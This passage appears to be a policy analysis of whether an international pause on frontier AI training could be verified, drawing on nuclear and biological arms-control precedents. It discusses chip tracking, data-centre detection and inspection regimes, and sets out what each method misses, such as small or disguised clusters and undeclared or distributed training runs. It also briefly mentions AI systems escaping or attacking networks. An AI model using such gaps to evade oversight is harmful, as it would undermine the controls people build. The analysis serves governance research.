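The second, longer pause began in October 2014, when the US government stopped funding "gain-of-function" projects expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading through the air between mammals. Steenhuysen (2017), in *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*, notes that federal laboratories had recently mishandled anthrax and avian flu. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research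 Projects* (2017).

The government ended its pause on gain-of-function research because it had a new review process, not because of a better vaccine or a safer laboratory. An advisory board had commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits, and officials would now judge each proposal against eight criteria. One requires researchers to show that no safer method would answer their question equally well. In CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch objects that researchers could always meet this criterion. For example, only a dangerous experiment can establish whether one particular strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets, but the answer may not be very useful. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins would have liked to see the process work before the pause ended.

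The pause covered only federal money, so it did not restrict privately funded or foreign research. NIH's director said in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* that the agency continued to fund some gain-of-function experiments throughout. The three-year pause was a real loss for the virologists it did affect. The review process did not settle the matter, and President Trump ordered another pause in May 2025.

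### Nuclear tests and biological weapons

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. No treaty required them to keep the pause. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

In 1963 the three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each country could detect such explosions from abroad, for example by sampling the air for fallout. Underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes, and the two superpowers could not agree on how many inspections to allow on their own territory, so they left underground tests out. The treaty has lasted for more than 60 years, partly because the countries gave up so little by signing it. They could still test underground, which kept most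 of the fallout out of the air, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

A treaty signed in 1974 came closer to a capability threshold. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismologists could estimate the size of an explosion only roughly, and the United States spent years accusing the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The treaty took effect only in 1990, after both sides agreed to measurements at the test sites. A complete test ban opened for signature in 1996. It isn't in force because the United States, China and others have not ratified it, but most countries have kept to it. By the 1990s, the main nuclear powers had carried out hundreds of tests and were learning to maintain their weapons with computer simulations.

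President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, which makes this the clearest example of unilateral restraint among these cases. The United States gave up little, since it kept its nuclear weapons and Nixon's advisers doubted that biological weapons had much military value. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons but includes no routine inspections.

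The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, hiding much of it in a nominally civilian network called Biopreparat. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Vaccines existed for only some of the agents. An attempt to add inspections to the treaty failed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft, partly because it feared exposing its own biodefence work and drug companies' secrets.

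### What made restraint last

The table treats the nuclear test moratorium and the 1963 treaty separately because they ended so differently.

| | Safeguard in sight | Could others see compliance? | What participants gave up | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Yes, weakened bacteria and secure laboratories | Mostly, through publications and grants | Some experiments for seven months | Ended as planned, under new rules |
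| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | A review process, but no new technical protection | Only for federally funded work | Some projects for three years | Ended when the review process was ready |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | No | Mostly | New weapon designs | The Soviet Union openly resumed |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Yes, against fallout | Yes | Little, as tests moved underground | Still in force |
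| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | Only against some agents | No | Little, for the United States | Still in force, but the Soviet Union secretly violated it |

The seven-month halt was easier to accept and quicker to end because scientists had a safeguard in sight and could say what they were waiting for. This supports the worry about open-ended AI caps, although a single case is weak evidence.

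The visibility of violations better explains which long-term limits worked. States kept to the treaty whose violations others could detect, while the Soviet Union cheated on the treaty that had no inspections. But visibility isn't enough to prevent violations. The test moratorium collapsed even though everyone could see the Soviet tests, because the Soviet Union thought they were worth the reaction.

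How much members must give up may matter as much as either. Both treaties left their members a substitute, underground tests in one case and nuclear weapons in the other. A company that stopped improving its models would have no comparable substitute if its rivals continued.

We can't use these cases to tell the three explanations apart. They are also a biased sample, because they include only limits that somebody managed to start. They leave out failures such as the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. A limit would also count as a success if cheating went undiscovered. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites an argument by Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. The American objection to biological inspections fits this argument well.

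### Finding the chips

Most proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement focus on the specialised chips used for training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the job into three parts: tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure that monitored chips are not used for anything forbidden.

New chips are the easiest to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, a single Dutch company makes the machines needed to make them, and three companies make the memory. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and governments could stop production if that failed.

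But many chips are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but located buildings that hold only 15% of the total. Epoch was looking for large facilities, not hidden ones, so a determined intelligence agency could find more. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect roughly a million chips to remain unaccounted for.

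Whether anyone can spot a hidden data centre depends mostly on its size. The next table measures size in Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. The last two columns show how long each facility would take to exceed the strictest and loosest training limits that Koopmanschap and Barten list, assuming each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| H100 chips | Power | What an observer could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
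|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling equipment on a fairly small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Coolers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside | 10 months | About 800 years |

In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. A constant 10 MW load stands out in electricity records, but it could also belong to a cryptocurrency mine or a factory.

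A limit of 10²⁷ operations would be fairly easy to check today, because anyone trying to exceed it within a year would need a facility with far more than 10,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult, though not impossible. A limit of 10²⁴ is much harder to enforce, because someone could exceed it in a month using chips in a building that looks like a supermarket.

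Efficiency gains would turn the first situation into the second. At the rate that Carlsmith cites, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take about 10²⁴ in less than seven years, or longer if a halt slowed progress. This would barely affect a one-year cap that gives engineers time to finish a biology filter, but a cap that stays in place until researchers solve misalignment could outlast the means of checking it.

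### Watching what the chips do

Once inspectors know where chips are, they have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted uses such as answering customers' questions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, suggests using power use, heat and network traffic as clues. It would also let inspectors limit how fast chips exchange data, because large training runs need much more communication between chips than answering questions does. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from permitted uses because much of it consists of running a model on practice tasks.

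Developers could also declare each training run and keep records of the code, the data and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would then repeat parts of the run to see whether they got the same result. This could expose a false record, but a secret run would leave no record to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, warns that developers are getting better at training one model across several distant sites, so a group of data centres that are each too small to matter could break the limit together.

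| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | New chips that never reach a registered data centre | Chips sold before tracking began |
| Satellite images | Data centres above about 10 MW | Small or disguised ones |
| Electricity records | Large, constant loads | Whether a load comes from AI |
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Missing chips and forbidden work | Undeclared sites |
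| Records of training runs | False claims about declared runs | Undeclared runs |
| Evaluators inside companies | Forbidden plans or code, and unexplained jumps in capability | Secret projects elsewhere |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies | Projects that nobody declared | Small teams that keep quiet |

None of the first four methods would reveal whether a developer had left virology out of its training data, because the chips would do the same work either way. An inspector would have to search the data or test the finished model, and the developer could restore the missing knowledge afterwards at little expense, given the right data. The narrow cap most practical for a single developer is therefore among the hardest for a rival to verify, while a crude limit on total compute is much easier to verify.

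### Evaluators and hidden research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on research that makes AI more capable. Several depend on people inside companies. Full-time auditors could work at each major developer, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Five or more employees from different departments could regularly sign statements that no forbidden work was under way. Whistleblowers could earn rewards, as they do for reporting securities fraud in the United States, where such rewards have totalled over $2 billion since 2010.

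Scher suggests that an AI system could read a company's code and report only violations, which might prevent the leaks to rival governments that Carlsmith fears. Both sides would have to trust the AI system, though, and the company would have to prove that it had submitted all its code.

Some limits would be easier for evaluators to check than others. METR struggled to tell whether Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, but it is much simpler to tell whether a company has started a large training run.

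Research on better algorithms is the largest gap, because so much of it needs little equipment. Scher cites a study which found that researchers used fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half of the innovations behind two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nobody has a reliable way to find every cluster that small. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, though, so a secret project would eventually need more chips and become easier to spot.

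Inspectors might do better by monitoring researchers. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, and guesses that making this research a crime would reduce it to 1–10% of its former level. That guess depends on humans doing the research. If AI systems do it instead, a team can copy them in minutes and run some on ordinary computers.

### How long there is to respond

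Catching a violation helps only if there is still time to respond. Gan models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower improves through its own research and by copying the leader. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower catches up in 12 months.

The time the follower needs to catch up shrinks as the pause goes on, because both countries keep installing chips. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, so after two years each country has 16 times as much. Research speed rises only with the square root of computing power, so the follower's own research would be four times as fast. Copying doesn't speed up in the same way, but the follower could still catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12.

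The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it needs to deter its rival from cheating. The agreement can last only while that monitoring costs no more than either country gains from the pause. In the example, it can last 18.9 months. This rises to 25.5 months if both countries verifiably commit to safety research, and to 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement fails from the start.

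Gan applies this to a proposal by the AI Futures Project, under which the United States and China would pause for five years from 2035. None of the periods in Gan's examples is close to five years. The numbers are illustrative and leave out the security risk of letting inspectors in, which would make the problem worse. A treaty that limited chip production as well as training, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would, could slow the loss of time to respond, but better algorithms would still shorten it.

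### Anthropic's June 2026 proposal

In *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay on recursive self-improvement published on 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, so that alignment research and society can keep up. They say a verifiable slowdown would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause too if such a system existed.

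Some news reports went further than the essay. The headline of *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) says the company urged "a global pause", but Anthropic offered only to study how a pause could work and to organise discussions about it.

Favaro and Clark acknowledge that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a country or company that continues while others pause could take the lead. Their precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors to missile sites under the treaty. Inspectors could count missiles and watch a factory gate. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of developing a forbidden missile. Favaro and Clark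 also point out that such inspection systems took decades to build, and they think there is less time than that for AI.

They write that a credible pause must specify what would start it, what would end it and who would decide, but they don't propose answers to any of these. The end condition is the hardest to specify for a risk without a safeguard, because two rivals could interpret "until alignment research catches up" very differently.

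Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University and a critic of the proposal, doubted that Anthropic wanted to slow down and saw "zero chance" that the industry would, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Other critics noted that the company had confidentially filed to sell shares days earlier. Anthropic delayed training that November, and the delay did not depend on rivals, which is modest evidence that the company was sincere.

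The Internet Governance Project (2026) thinks Anthropic is working on the wrong problem. It argues that even if inspectors could reliably detect cheating, rival states wouldn't want to expose their technology to inspection, and nobody could force a large country to comply. The group bases this partly on its own attempts to promote a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks. Everyone knew what such a body should do, but governments would not commit to it. The objection is strong against a worldwide pause that every government must join, but weaker against an agreement between the United States and China, because each could respond to cheating by resuming development, as in Gan's model, without forcing the other to stop.

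China is also Goldstein's main concern in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026). He observes that the essay never mentions China, although a global pause is impossible without it, and that any pause would require control of the chip supply chain. Soon after the essay appeared, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and Fortune reports that both were suspended for several weeks. A government that treats models as national security assets will be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors examine them.

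Verification could also worsen the companies' antitrust problem. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) points out that binding promises, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause more effective, but would also help prove in court that competitors had agreed to restrict output. He describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a safety test, others pause work on similar models, and all resume once they meet set safety thresholds. The scheme would be easier to defend legally if each company signed a separate contract with an independent auditor. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring the pause, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring.

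### Where talks stand

Diplomats have so far focused on principles, outside tests and the exchange of information. An incident hotline between the United States and China would be among the most modest steps. Either government could use it to warn the other that an AI system had escaped or attacked a network, before the other mistook the event for a deliberate attack. It would not restrict what either country trained. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty less than two months later. The crisis probably led to both agreements, so setting up an AI hotline would not necessarily lead to a treaty.

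On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside tests "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the text has no deadlines or common risk limits. This makes the text weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024, which included a promise to stop in the extreme case.

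Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). Such a framework could include a cap, but his call does not commit any country to one.

Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham worries that AI may soon improve itself without human direction. The compact as announced sets no limit on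 training or capability, but if it required people to direct all AI research, it could slow recursive self-improvement, much as the SAFE AI Act might in the United States.

None of these initiatives would cap what an AI model can do. Independent checks and shared incident reports could still make a later cap easier to verify if the United States and China take part.
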